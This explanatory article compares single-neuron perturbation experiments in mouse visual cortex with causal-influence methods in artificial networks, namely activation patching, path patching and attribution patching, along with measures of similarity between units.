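# Causal influence between units in trained neural networks and its relation to feature similarity

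## The question and the experiment it comes from

Neural networks, in brains and computers, consist of many units that compute their activity from one another's, so a change to one unit spreads to others. The causal influence of one unit on another is how much the second's activity changes when someone sets the first's to a new value and keeps the input the same. Feature similarity is how alike two units are in what they respond to. Does influence depend on similarity, and if so, do similar units raise or lower each other's activity? The question applies to any neural network, but its cleanest experimental version comes from neuroscience.

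Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, used light to make one neuron at a time fire in awake mice and recorded the activity of its neighbours. V1 is the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons respond most to stripes at one angle and less as the stripes rotate away from it. A neuron's tuning is how its response depends on a property of the stimulus, and two neurons have similar tuning when the same stimuli activate both.

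Earlier work gave reasons to expect either answer. Experiments had found that excitatory neurons with similar tuning are directly connected more often and more strongly, which suggests that a neuron should raise the activity of similarly tuned neurons. Chettih and Harvey call this feature amplification. Much theoretical work suggested the opposite, because two neurons that respond to the same thing are partly redundant, and the code improves if each suppresses the other. They call this feature competition. Both hypotheses are comparative. Competition means that a neuron suppresses similarly tuned neurons *more* than dissimilarly tuned ones, so suppressing all its neighbours equally would not count as competition.

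Neither wiring diagrams nor recordings could answer the question. A map of direct connections leaves out the effects a neuron has through chains of intermediate cells, some of them inhibitory. Recordings show which neurons fire together, but two neurons can fire together because they share an input, even if neither affects the other.

### How the experiment worked

The experiment used two proteins added to neurons. One glows when a neuron is active, so a microscope can record the activity of hundreds of cells at once. The other makes a neuron fire when laser light hits it. Only a sparse set of excitatory neurons had this second protein, about 20 to 60 in each patch of cortex, so stray light was less likely to activate a cell other than the target. Each stimulation added about six spikes over a quarter of a second, which kept the target's activity within the range that a good visual stimulus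 produces.

Each session alternated between two kinds of block. In tuning blocks, the mouse saw striped patterns drifting across a screen, with direction, stripe width and rate of drift drawn at random, and the laser did not stimulate any cells. In influence blocks, faint patterns drifted in eight directions while the laser hit one target per second. Some targets were control sites with no light-sensitive cell.

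In 28 experiments on ten mice, Chettih and Harvey recorded 8,552 neurons. They aimed a laser at 539 neurons, of which 518 responded reliably, and at 295 control sites. They excluded pairs closer than 25 micrometres because the laser might have reached both cells. That left 153,689 pairs of one stimulated and one recorded neuron. Their similarity analysis used the 64,845 pairs in which a tuning model fitted both neurons well.

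Influence was a normalised difference. Write $a_{n,i}$ for the activity of recorded neuron $n$ on trial $i$. From it they subtracted the neuron's mean activity on control trials with the same visual stimulus, then divided by the standard deviation of that difference over all trials:

$$\Delta_{n,i} = \frac{a_{n,i} - \langle a_{n}\rangle_{\text{control, same stimulus}}}{\text{s.d. over all trials}}$$

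The influence of a target on neuron $n$ is the average of $\Delta_{n,i}$ over the trials on which the laser hit that target. A value of −0.1 means that the neuron's activity fell, on average, by a tenth of its own trial-to-trial spread. Subtracting the activity on control trials removes the effect of the stimulus. Dividing by the spread is necessary because calcium imaging gives no reliable absolute spike counts, so raw changes in two neurons are not comparable.

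To measure similarity, they fitted each neuron's responses with a smooth function of the pattern's properties and the mouse's running speed. Two neurons' signal correlation is the correlation between their predicted responses. Their noise correlation is the correlation between their residuals, and it measures the trial-to-trial variation they share that the stimulus does not explain. They then regressed influence on distance, signal correlation and noise correlation together, with interaction terms. Plotting influence against signal correlation alone could have misled them, because neurons close to each other tend to have higher correlations of both kinds, and pairs with a high signal correlation tend to have a high noise correlation too.

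### What it found

Stimulating one neuron changed another's activity by only about 2.1% of its trial-to-trial variability, or 5.4% of its average activity. Chettih and Harvey repeated the measurement 150 to 200 times for each pair, and they estimate that they would need about 2,500 repeats for a single pair's signal to equal the noise. The measured value for any one pair is therefore mostly noise, and the findings are averages over thousands of pairs.

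On average an excitatory neuron suppressed the others, but the effect varied with distance. Neurons less than 70 micrometres away became more active, suppression peaked at around 110 micrometres, and beyond 300 micrometres excitation and suppression roughly cancelled.

With distance and noise correlation in the regression, signal correlation had a negative coefficient (P = 0.0004), and its interaction with distance was close to zero. The more similar two neurons were in tuning, the more one suppressed the other, at all the distances examined. Noise correlation had the opposite relation to influence, although it correlates with signal correlation. Nearby pairs with higher noise correlation had more positive influence. Similarity in preferred orientation and in temporal frequency (how many stripes pass per second) predicted suppression. Similarity in spatial frequency (how fine the stripes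 are) and in running speed did not, although the neurons had robust tuning to both.

The laser might have weakly excited the cells around the target as well. To check whether this explained the effects, Chettih and Harvey reran the regression, replacing the target's similarity with the average similarity of the neurons nearest to it. The effects disappeared, which is good evidence that the tuning of the stimulated neuron itself was responsible.

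They also checked whether the suppression affected the population as a whole. For each of four orientations, they identified the direction in population activity typical of a response to that orientation. When the pattern on the screen matched the stimulated neuron's preferred orientation, the response along that direction dropped by about 2%. Activity along a direction that weights all neurons equally did not change significantly, so a general decrease in activity does not explain the drop. A decoder that predicted the orientation from the other neurons' activity also performed about 2% worse on those trials.

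The rule had an exception among pairs with the most extreme moment-to-moment correlations, the top and bottom 2.5%, where the relation between influence and signal correlation turned positive. The most strongly correlated neurons excited each other. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, found the same reversal in a model of the circuit, with suppression at moderate similarity and excitation at very high similarity.

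Later experiments complicate these findings but don't overturn them. The centre and surround seem to be general. In *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex*, Khoury, Ferrone and Runyan (2025) stimulated single neurons in two other cortical areas and found both, though with different widths. The effect of tuning is less straightforward. In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024) stimulated groups of ten neurons while the mouse looked at a grey screen. Most of the effect was again suppression, but similarly tuned cells within 30 micrometres of a target became more active.

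Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, varied the number of neurons they stimulated from one to a hundred, again with no visual stimulus. Driving one or two neurons with the same preferred orientation made a decoder less likely to read that orientation from the surrounding cells, while driving ten or more made it more likely. The same circuit can evidently produce either effect, depending on how many neurons are driven at once. For the small groups, similarly tuned cells had the same average response as cells tuned to the perpendicular orientation, and the suppression appeared only in the pattern of activity across the population.

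### The same question in an artificial network

Asking this question of artificial networks is easier with broader terms. A *unit* is any part of a network whose activity someone can read and change on its own. In the mouse, a unit is a neuron, but in an artificial network it can also be something larger or more abstract. A *feature* is the property of the input that a unit responds to, such as a stripe at 45 degrees. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* gives examples of units in image networks that detect cars, curves and floppy ears. *Influence* is the change in a target unit's activity when someone sets a source unit to another value while keeping the input the same.

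A unit may raise the activity of units that respond to similar features (*like excites like*) or lower it (*like suppresses like*). As in the mouse experiment, the test compares the effects on similar and dissimilar units, because a unit may raise or lower the activity of all downstream units regardless of what they respond to.

An artificial network arranges its units in layers. Each unit multiplies the activities of the units in the layer before by a set of numbers, its weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. For unit $j$ in layer $l$:

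$$h_j^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_{ji}\, h_i^{(l-1)} + b_j\Big)$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ until the network does its task. Because of ReLU, a unit cannot go below zero, so suppressing a unit that is already at zero does not change its activity.

The right-hand side of the equation contains units from layer $l-1$ and none from layer $l$. If someone sets one unit of a layer to a new value, the other units of that layer do not move during that pass through the network. The influence is exactly zero. Take two edge detectors with nearly identical incoming weights. Their signal correlation is close to 1, and neither has any effect on the other. (Some designs add a normalisation step that divides each unit by a statistic of the whole layer. After that step, a change to one unit does rescale the rest.)

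Neurons in the cortical layer that Chettih and Harvey studied connect to one another, and the experiment measured the influence that travels through those connections and the loops they form. A plain feedforward network has no connections between units in the same layer, so the mouse experiment has no exact counterpart there. But earlier layers do influence later ones, so one can ask whether a unit raises or lowers the activity of later units that respond to similar things.

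Recurrent networks come closer to the cortex. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, and its units feed back into themselves:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $U$ holds the input weights, and $W$ holds the weights between units. Unit $i$ affects unit $j$ one step later, and after a few steps the effect may have passed through many other units and come back. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* repeated the mouse experiment in a simulated recurrent network and found a similar result, in which extra input to a single model neuron suppressed similarly tuned ones.

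Language models use a third arrangement, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token's position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. The running sum is the residual stream, an idea that course material from the Bau Lab traces to a post by the AI company Anthropic. The reading notes *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) write one block of a transformer as

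$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1})$$

where each $h$ is an attention head, a component that copies information from one token's position to another, and $m$ is an ordinary feedforward layer. All the heads in a layer read the same $x_i$, so they cannot affect one another within that layer, just as in the feedforward case. But since the layers only ever add to the stream, what a unit writes in layer 2 is still there for a unit in layer 20 to read, unless something in between has cancelled it. Influence can therefore skip layers, and through attention it can pass from one position in the text to a later one.

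Single neurons are often awkward units to study in these models because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, small network to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The small network is a sparse autoencoder if it reconstructs the same activations, and a transcoder if it predicts a layer's output from its input. Each direction in the dictionary is called a *dictionary feature*, and it often corresponds to something a person can name. An experimenter can turn a feature up or down like a neuron, so it also counts as a unit.

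### What an artificial network offers

Much of the effort in the mouse experiment went into problems that do not arise in software. An artificial network gives the same output for the same input every time, apart from rounding, if random elements such as dropout are switched off. Two runs, one with the source unit changed and one without, are therefore enough to measure its influence on every later unit. The 2,500 repeats, the control sites and the exclusion zone around the target are unnecessary. There is also no noise correlation to separate from signal correlation, because nothing varies once the input is fixed. If the network's units have no position in space, the regression does not need a distance term either.

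According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, an essay on the advantages of studying artificial networks, it is also not unusual to have the responses of every neuron in a network to millions of natural stimuli. Chettih and Harvey had recordings of 8,552 neurons from ten animals and had to estimate each neuron's tuning from about a thousand trials.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute what they do, as a sort of connectomics for artificial systems. Connectomics is the mapping of every connection in a nervous system. Maps of the mouse cortex often reach less than 50 micrometres from a given cell, whereas the weights of a trained network are all known. But a weight shows only what one unit could do to another, and how much it matters on a given input depends on everything else that is active. For example, Anthropic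 describes a one-layer language model finishing the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which one path runs directly through the residual stream from the token "IN" to the output. The largest weight on that path favours the continuation "utions", which does not fit this word.

The last advantage of artificial networks is that experimenters can intervene more freely. Chettih and Harvey could only add spikes, and only in excitatory neurons that carried the light-sensitive protein. In an artificial network, an experimenter can set any unit to any value, including zero or its value on another input, and can isolate a single connection by holding every other route fixed. Chettih and Harvey took care to keep the stimulated neurons within their normal range of activity, but an experimenter can force an artificial unit to a value that no real input would produce. This may push the rest of the network into states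 that never occur in ordinary use, where the measured influence is weak evidence of how the network normally works.

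## Measuring influence by changing one unit

Measuring influence takes two runs on the same input, one normal and one with the source unit set to a new value. If $h_j(x)$ is the activity of target unit $j$ on input $x$, the influence of source unit $i$ is

$$I_{i \to j} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,h_j(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h_i = v)) - h_j(x)\,\big]$$

where $v$ is the new value and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over a set of inputs.

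The notation do($h_i = v$), from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means setting $h_i$ to $v$ regardless of the value the input would have given it. Observing that $h_i = v$ only selects the inputs on which the unit already has that value. When one of the two near-identical edge detectors described earlier is at zero, the other is almost always near zero too, but do($h_1 = 0$) does not change the second.

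Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, replace $h_j$ in this formula with a score for the network's output, such as the log-probability of the correct next word. Much of the work on language models does the same, because researchers want to know which units matter for some behaviour. But the target can be any number the network computes, including another unit's activity.

Kramár and colleagues also drop the sign, since they want to rank units by importance. Testing whether similar units excite each other requires both the sign of the effect and the direction in which the source unit's activity changed. Chettih and Harvey made neurons fire more, so a fall in a neighbour's activity meant suppression. Setting an active unit to zero lowers its activity, so a rise in the target's activity means suppression.

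Averaging over inputs can hide an effect. If a source raises the target on half the inputs and lowers it on the other half, the mean may be close to zero. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team found connections in language models whose estimated effect was positive on some examples of a task and negative on others.

One changed run, in which unit $i$ is set to a new value, shows the effect on every later unit. These effects fill row $i$ of an influence matrix, with the effect on unit $j$ in column $j$. For each input, a network of $n$ units needs $n$ changed runs and one normal run, which is easy for a few thousand units. In a language model, the same neuron counts as a separate unit at each token's position, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion such units for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B. The full matrix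 for that prompt would take 2.7 billion runs and have more than $10^{18}$ entries that could differ from zero. Researchers therefore measure selected rows, use larger units such as attention heads, or estimate the entries from gradients.

### Choosing the new value

The result depends on the value $v$ assigned to the source. *Zero ablation* sets the source to zero, and *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a dataset. A third method copies the value that the unit takes on another input. A fourth adds random numbers to the vectors that represent the input tokens, which disturbs the whole network, and then restores one unit at a time to its undisturbed value.

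Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider replacing an activation with its mean slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. ReLU units are an exception, since they output zero when they are off. An attention head may never output zero, so setting its output to zero can push the network outside its normal range.

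Copying a unit's value from another input is more selective than either kind of ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A unit active on this prompt may encode that the text is English, that it states a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating the unit removes all the information it carries. Copying its value from "The Louvre is in" changes only the information about the landmark. Copying it from an Italian translation of the original prompt would change the information about the language and keep the landmark the same.

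A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that a target unit computes

$$\text{target} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b - 1)$$

On some input, $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, and the average of $b$ over the dataset is 1. The sum inside the ReLU is $-2$, so the target is 0. The weight of $b$ is negative, so $b$ is a suppressor. But the derivative of the target with respect to $b$ is 0, since a small change in $b$ leaves the sum negative. Mean ablation replaces 3 with 1, which raises the sum to 0, so the target stays at 0. Only zero ablation detects the suppression, because it raises the sum to 1 and the target from 0 to 1.

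If $a$ is 3 instead, the target starts at 2 and all three methods reveal it:

| Method | Change in target when $a = 1$ | Change in target when $a = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative times the change in $b$ from 3 to 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Mean ablation ($b$ from 3 to 1) | 0 | +2 |
| Zero ablation ($b$ from 3 to 0) | +1 | +3 |

The two ablations give the true effects of two different changes, and the derivative gives the true effect of a very small change. When $a = 1$, $b$ has to fall by more than 2 before the target changes.

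Suppression is harder to detect than excitation because a ReLU unit at zero cannot fall further. An experimenter who *raised* $b$, as Chettih and Harvey raised a neuron's firing, would find no effect on this input. If the target is off for most inputs, the average will understate how strongly $b$ suppresses it. The experimenter can instead record the sum that enters the ReLU, which falls by 1 for every unit increase in $b$, whatever the value of $a$, but some of the changes recorded this way never reach the rest of the network.

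### Activation patching in both directions

*Activation patching* is the usual name for copying a unit's activity from one run into another. With the two landmark prompts, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on "The Louvre is in" and save the activity of the source unit.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the target.
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite the source with its saved value.
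4. Subtract the target's activity in step 2 from its activity in step 3.

When the target is the model's output, the experimenter can check how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Researchers usually call the prompt on which the network shows the behaviour of interest *clean* and the other prompt *corrupted*. *Noising* copies a value from the corrupted run into the clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the source was necessary to maintain it. *Denoising* copies a value from the clean run into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, the source was sufficient to restore it.

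Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why noising and denoising are not mirror images. Suppose that a target is active only if sources A and B are both active. Noising either source turns the target off, so noising reveals both. Denoising one source does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. If the target needs only A *or* B, denoising either source restores it, while noising one leaves it unchanged because the other is enough. Two sources that respond to the same feature may well be related in this second way. An experimenter who only ablates units one at a time may then conclude that neither influences the target, although each could drive it alone.

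Denoising can also make a late unit appear sufficient even though its saved value depends on earlier units. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words and promotes the answer. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. But denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value comes from a run in which everything before it was intact.

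*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that changing a behaviour by changing some units does not show that those units are its mechanism, though researchers often draw this conclusion. Other units might do the same job equally well. The paper treats necessity as a claim that the output on a particular input would have been different without these units. Testing that claim requires deciding what else to hold fixed, since other units may make up for the missing ones. The paper recommends patching in both directions as a practical step towards supporting claims about mechanism.

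### Path patching and the direct effect

Overwriting a unit changes everything downstream of it, so the difference in the target is the total effect, through all routes together. The direct effect is what remains when every unit between the source and the target keeps its normal value:

$$D_{i \to j}(x) = h_j\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h_i = v),\ \mathrm{do}(h_k = h_k(x)) \text{ for all } k \text{ in between}\big) - h_j(x)$$

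Path patching measures the direct effect of a source unit on a target unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes it as an extension of activation patching to the edges of the network's computational graph. The calculation is short in a transformer because the target reads from the residual stream, which is a running sum. The experimenter takes this sum from the normal run, subtracts the source's original contribution, and adds the contribution the source would have made at its new value. The experimenter then recomputes only the target's activity from the altered sum.

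The direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a source excites a target through a weight of +2. It also excites an intermediate unit through a weight of +1, which inhibits the target through a weight of −3. As long as all three units stay above zero, raising the source by 1 has a direct effect of +2 and an indirect effect of −3, so the total effect is −1. If the source and target respond to similar features, someone looking only at the direct connection would conclude that like excites like, even though the total effect is that like suppresses like. Direct connections and measured influence disagreed in the same way in the mouse cortex.

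In Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect on the output by its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Two neurons in their example had ratios of about 5 and 12, which means that effects through other routes cancelled most of their direct effects.

Path patching also helps distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In the first, A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that A has a direct effect on C only in the second.

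### Estimating influence from gradients

*Attribution patching* replaces the second run with a derivative:

$$\hat{I}_{i \to j} = (v - h_i)\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_i}$$

A linear approximation estimates a source unit's influence on a target by multiplying the change in the source's value by the derivative of the target with respect to the source. Two forward runs give the old and new values of all units, and one backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the derivative of the target with respect to every earlier unit. An intervention fills one row of the influence matrix with one source's effects on all later units, while a backward pass fills one column with the estimated effects of all earlier units on one target. The method therefore needs little computation for a few targets, but the full matrix still takes one backward pass per unit.

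Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching as a filter. They use it to estimate every unit's effect, then patch the units with the largest estimates, in descending order, to measure their effects exactly. The exact measurements show which of these effects were overestimated. Underestimates are a bigger problem because the units they filter out are not measured exactly.

They identify two causes of underrating. The first is a flat region, as in the ReLU example, where the derivative is zero although a large change would matter. In transformers, such regions often occur in attention. A head turns its scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1, and when one weight is close to 1, small changes in the scores barely affect it. The improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly at the new value and uses the gradient only for the later steps.

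The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a source has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, its total effect is +1, and a 10% error in the indirect effect can bring the estimate close to zero. AtP\* repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. This ranks units by importance more accurately, but it no longer distinguishes excitation from suppression.

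Integrated gradients is a more general fix. It averages the derivative over points on the way from the old value to the new one, rather than taking it only at the old value. In the ReLU example, as $b$ goes from 3 to 0, the derivative is 0 for the first two thirds and −1 for the rest. The average is −1/3, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives +1, the true effect. With a finite number of points, the answer is approximate. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use ten points in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and with their spacing the estimate here would be 1.2.

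Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with the second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes. For a single number the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{I}_{i \to j} + \tfrac{1}{2}(v - h_i)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 h_j}{\partial h_i^2}$$

Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score close to 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In tests on Pythia-410M, a smaller model of the same family, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

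The same paper found that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the changed unit. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature that caused the error (r = 0.04), and corrections based on the activation function's curvature made the estimates far worse. This limits how much a correction can help if it uses only the next step of the computation.

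A second derivative does not help with the ReLU example, because ReLU is made of two straight pieces and its second derivative is zero on both sides of the bend. Zhang and Wang's analysis assumes smooth functions, which many language models use in place of ReLU. Their multi-step version, which divides the change into smaller steps and recomputes the derivatives at each one, does better. With five steps it would give 0.6, while the true value is 1.

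### Dictionary features and what they leave out

The same methods work on dictionary features, with one complication. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations imperfectly. If an experimenter simply put the reconstruction in place of the original, the network's behaviour would change before any intervention took place. Marks and colleagues avoid this by writing the activations $\mathbf{x}$ as

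$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $f_i$ is the activity of dictionary feature $i$, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its direction, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the reconstruction error, whatever the features fail to capture. They keep $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ in the sum, so the network computes exactly what it did before. To ablate feature $i$, they set $f_i$ to zero and leave the other terms of that sum alone.

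Marks and colleagues also treat each error term as a unit and estimate its influence in the same way, which shows how much of an effect passes through parts of the activations that no feature explains. In Pythia-70M, the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance. Fewer than 100 units of the feature graph accounted for most of the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But performance dropped severely when they removed the error terms in the residual stream, so the errors evidently carry information that the network uses.

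In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used this kind of ablation to find which feature gives Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the information that the word "short" begins with S. They trained a linear classifier to find the direction in activation space that represents "starts with S". One dictionary feature was closely aligned with this direction and active on most words that begin with S, but it was inactive on "short". Ablating a feature for the word "short" itself had by far the largest effect. This feature's cosine similarity with the direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When they removed the part of its direction that lay along the classifier's, ablating it no longer had much effect.

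For a given input, a feature's effect thus depends on both its activity and its direction. Anyone who predicted influence only from the angle between directions would have picked the inactive feature.

### How the methods compare in practice

In 2023, researchers were patching language models in many different ways. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether the differences mattered, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding noise to the vectors of the key words, and replacing those words with similar ones, such as one landmark with another.

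The two methods gave different results. With noise, the middle feedforward layers of GPT-2 XL appeared especially important for recalling facts, with a peak two to five times as high as with word replacement. Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, which uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that perform this task. Noise made one helpful head look harmful. It also disrupted the heads that copy the answer, which normally gave "Mary" 58% of their attention. With noise, the two names received 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing words whenever possible.

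The choice of output measure mattered too. With the names swapped, the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03 on average, and the test missed one of two known harmful heads. A ReLU unit at zero poses the same problem. Zhang and Nanda recommended using the difference between the raw scores of the right and wrong names, which has no lower limit and revealed both heads.

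Two years later, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared ways of finding the parts of a model that perform a task. Each method ranks the connections between components. The test keeps the top-ranked connections, replaces everything else with values from another input, and measures how closely the reduced model matches the full one. A score of 0 is perfect. Here are some scores for the indirect object task:

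| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, values from another input | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Similarity of output and input vectors | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients between two inputs did best on average across the tasks. Replacing components with values from another input worked better than replacing them with mean values, but the test makes the same kind of replacement, which favours such methods.

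Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 but did poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that it changes one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Zhang and Nanda had already found that restoring several neighbouring layers at once usually had a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Even exact measurements of single influences therefore do not determine what a group of units will do.

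The method in the last row is the most relevant to similarity. It keeps a connection if the vector one component writes closely resembles the vector the next one reads, without any intervention. It beat random ranking in 8 of the 11 combinations of task and model but generally did worse than the gradient methods, so this kind of similarity carried some information about influence but was a weak substitute for measuring it.

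The benchmark's open competition later that year produced further gains. Arad and colleagues report that averaging four estimation methods gave the best circuits by a second score, which is higher for circuits whose components help the model answer correctly. Another team discarded connections whose estimated sign changed between samples of the data. This method matched or beat the earlier results on most tasks, but it did worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 against 0.14 for integrated gradients alone.

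MIB tests whether a method selects the right set of components, but studying influence and similarity requires accurate values for single units. Zhang and Wang come closer to testing this, because they compare estimates with exact patching one component at a time. They average the error over the five components with the largest true effects and report it as a share of the range of true effects. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, attribution patching had an error of 18%, which their five-step correction reduced to 3%. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correction reduced the error from 20% to 3.5%. Integrated gradients was about as accurate on the smaller models, but on models the size of Llama-3.1 8B it would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task.

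On prompts that ask for facts, the errors were much larger. Attribution patching was off by 42% to 69%, depending on the model, and the five-step correction reduced this only to 32% to 64%. Errors from flat regions and cancellation aren't random, so averaging over thousands of pairs of units won't reliably remove them. They are most likely where a target is off or where other routes oppose a direct connection. If either condition is more common among similar units, gradients alone would give the wrong relation between similarity and influence.

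## Measuring how similar two units are

Two units can be similar in what activates them, in their input and output weights, or in the effects of changing them. Chettih and Harvey compared neurons by what activated them, because they could record responses but could not see the connections. In an artificial network, all three comparisons are possible, and the same pair can be similar by one measure but not by another.

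### Similarity of responses

Signal correlation compares two units' activities over a set of inputs. If $\bar h_i$ is the average activity of unit $i$ over the set, then

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_x (h_i(x)-\bar h_i)(h_j(x)-\bar h_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (h_i(x)-\bar h_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x (h_j(x)-\bar h_j)^2}}$$

The value runs from −1 to 1. Computing it requires only recorded activities, so it works for any two units, including units in different layers. But the value depends on the inputs used. A unit that detects vertical stripes and one that detects red objects may be uncorrelated on a varied set of images but strongly correlated on a set in which every red object has vertical stripes.

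Jaccard overlap counts only whether the units are active, not how strongly. If $A_i$ is the set of inputs on which unit $i$ is active, then

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

The Jaccard similarity of two units is the share of inputs that activate both among those that activate at least one. It requires a threshold for counting a unit as active. Zero is the natural choice for ReLU units and dictionary features, but attention heads have no natural threshold.

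Both measures barely distinguish unrelated units from mutually exclusive ones when the units are rarely active. Suppose two features are either on or off, and each is on for 1% of tokens. If they are independent, their correlation is 0 and their Jaccard overlap is about 0.005. If they are never on together, like features for "Monday" and "Tuesday", their correlation is about −0.01 and their overlap is 0.

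### Similarity of weights

A unit's read weights $\mathbf{u}_i$ are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and its write weights $\mathbf{v}_i$ determine what it adds to the next layer or to the residual stream. A dictionary feature has both, one vector in the autoencoder's encoder and one in its decoder. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{u}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{u}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{u}_j\rVert}, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_j\rVert}$$

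Neither cosine needs data, but the two units must read from or write to the same place. In a plain feedforward network, this restricts the comparison to units in the same layer. Transformer layers share the residual stream, so the comparison can cross layers, though the directions in use may change from layer to layer. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the main directions in the dictionaries of adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. On a scale where 1 means the directions span the same space, the first two layers scored 0.26 and later pairs above 0.9.

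Units with similar read weights do not always respond alike. Before the ReLU, the correlation between two units' sums is

$$\frac{\mathbf{u}_i^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{u}_j}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{u}_i^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{u}_i)(\mathbf{u}_j^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{u}_j)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of their inputs. This equals the cosine for every pair only if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. If two units read from entirely different inputs, their cosine is 0, but their correlation is 1 if those inputs always rise and fall together.

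### Similarity of effects

The methods for measuring influence also provide a measure of similarity. Let $\mathbf{e}_i(x)$ be the list of changes that an intervention on unit $i$ causes in a chosen set of targets on input $x$. The similarity of two units' downstream effects is then

$$E_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(\mathbf{e}_i(x),\,\mathbf{e}_j(x))\big]$$

This measure takes the most work, because an experimenter has to intervene on both units and choose the targets and the new values. Ablation also requires inputs on which both units are active. If two units are never active together, the experimenter can only compare their average effects.

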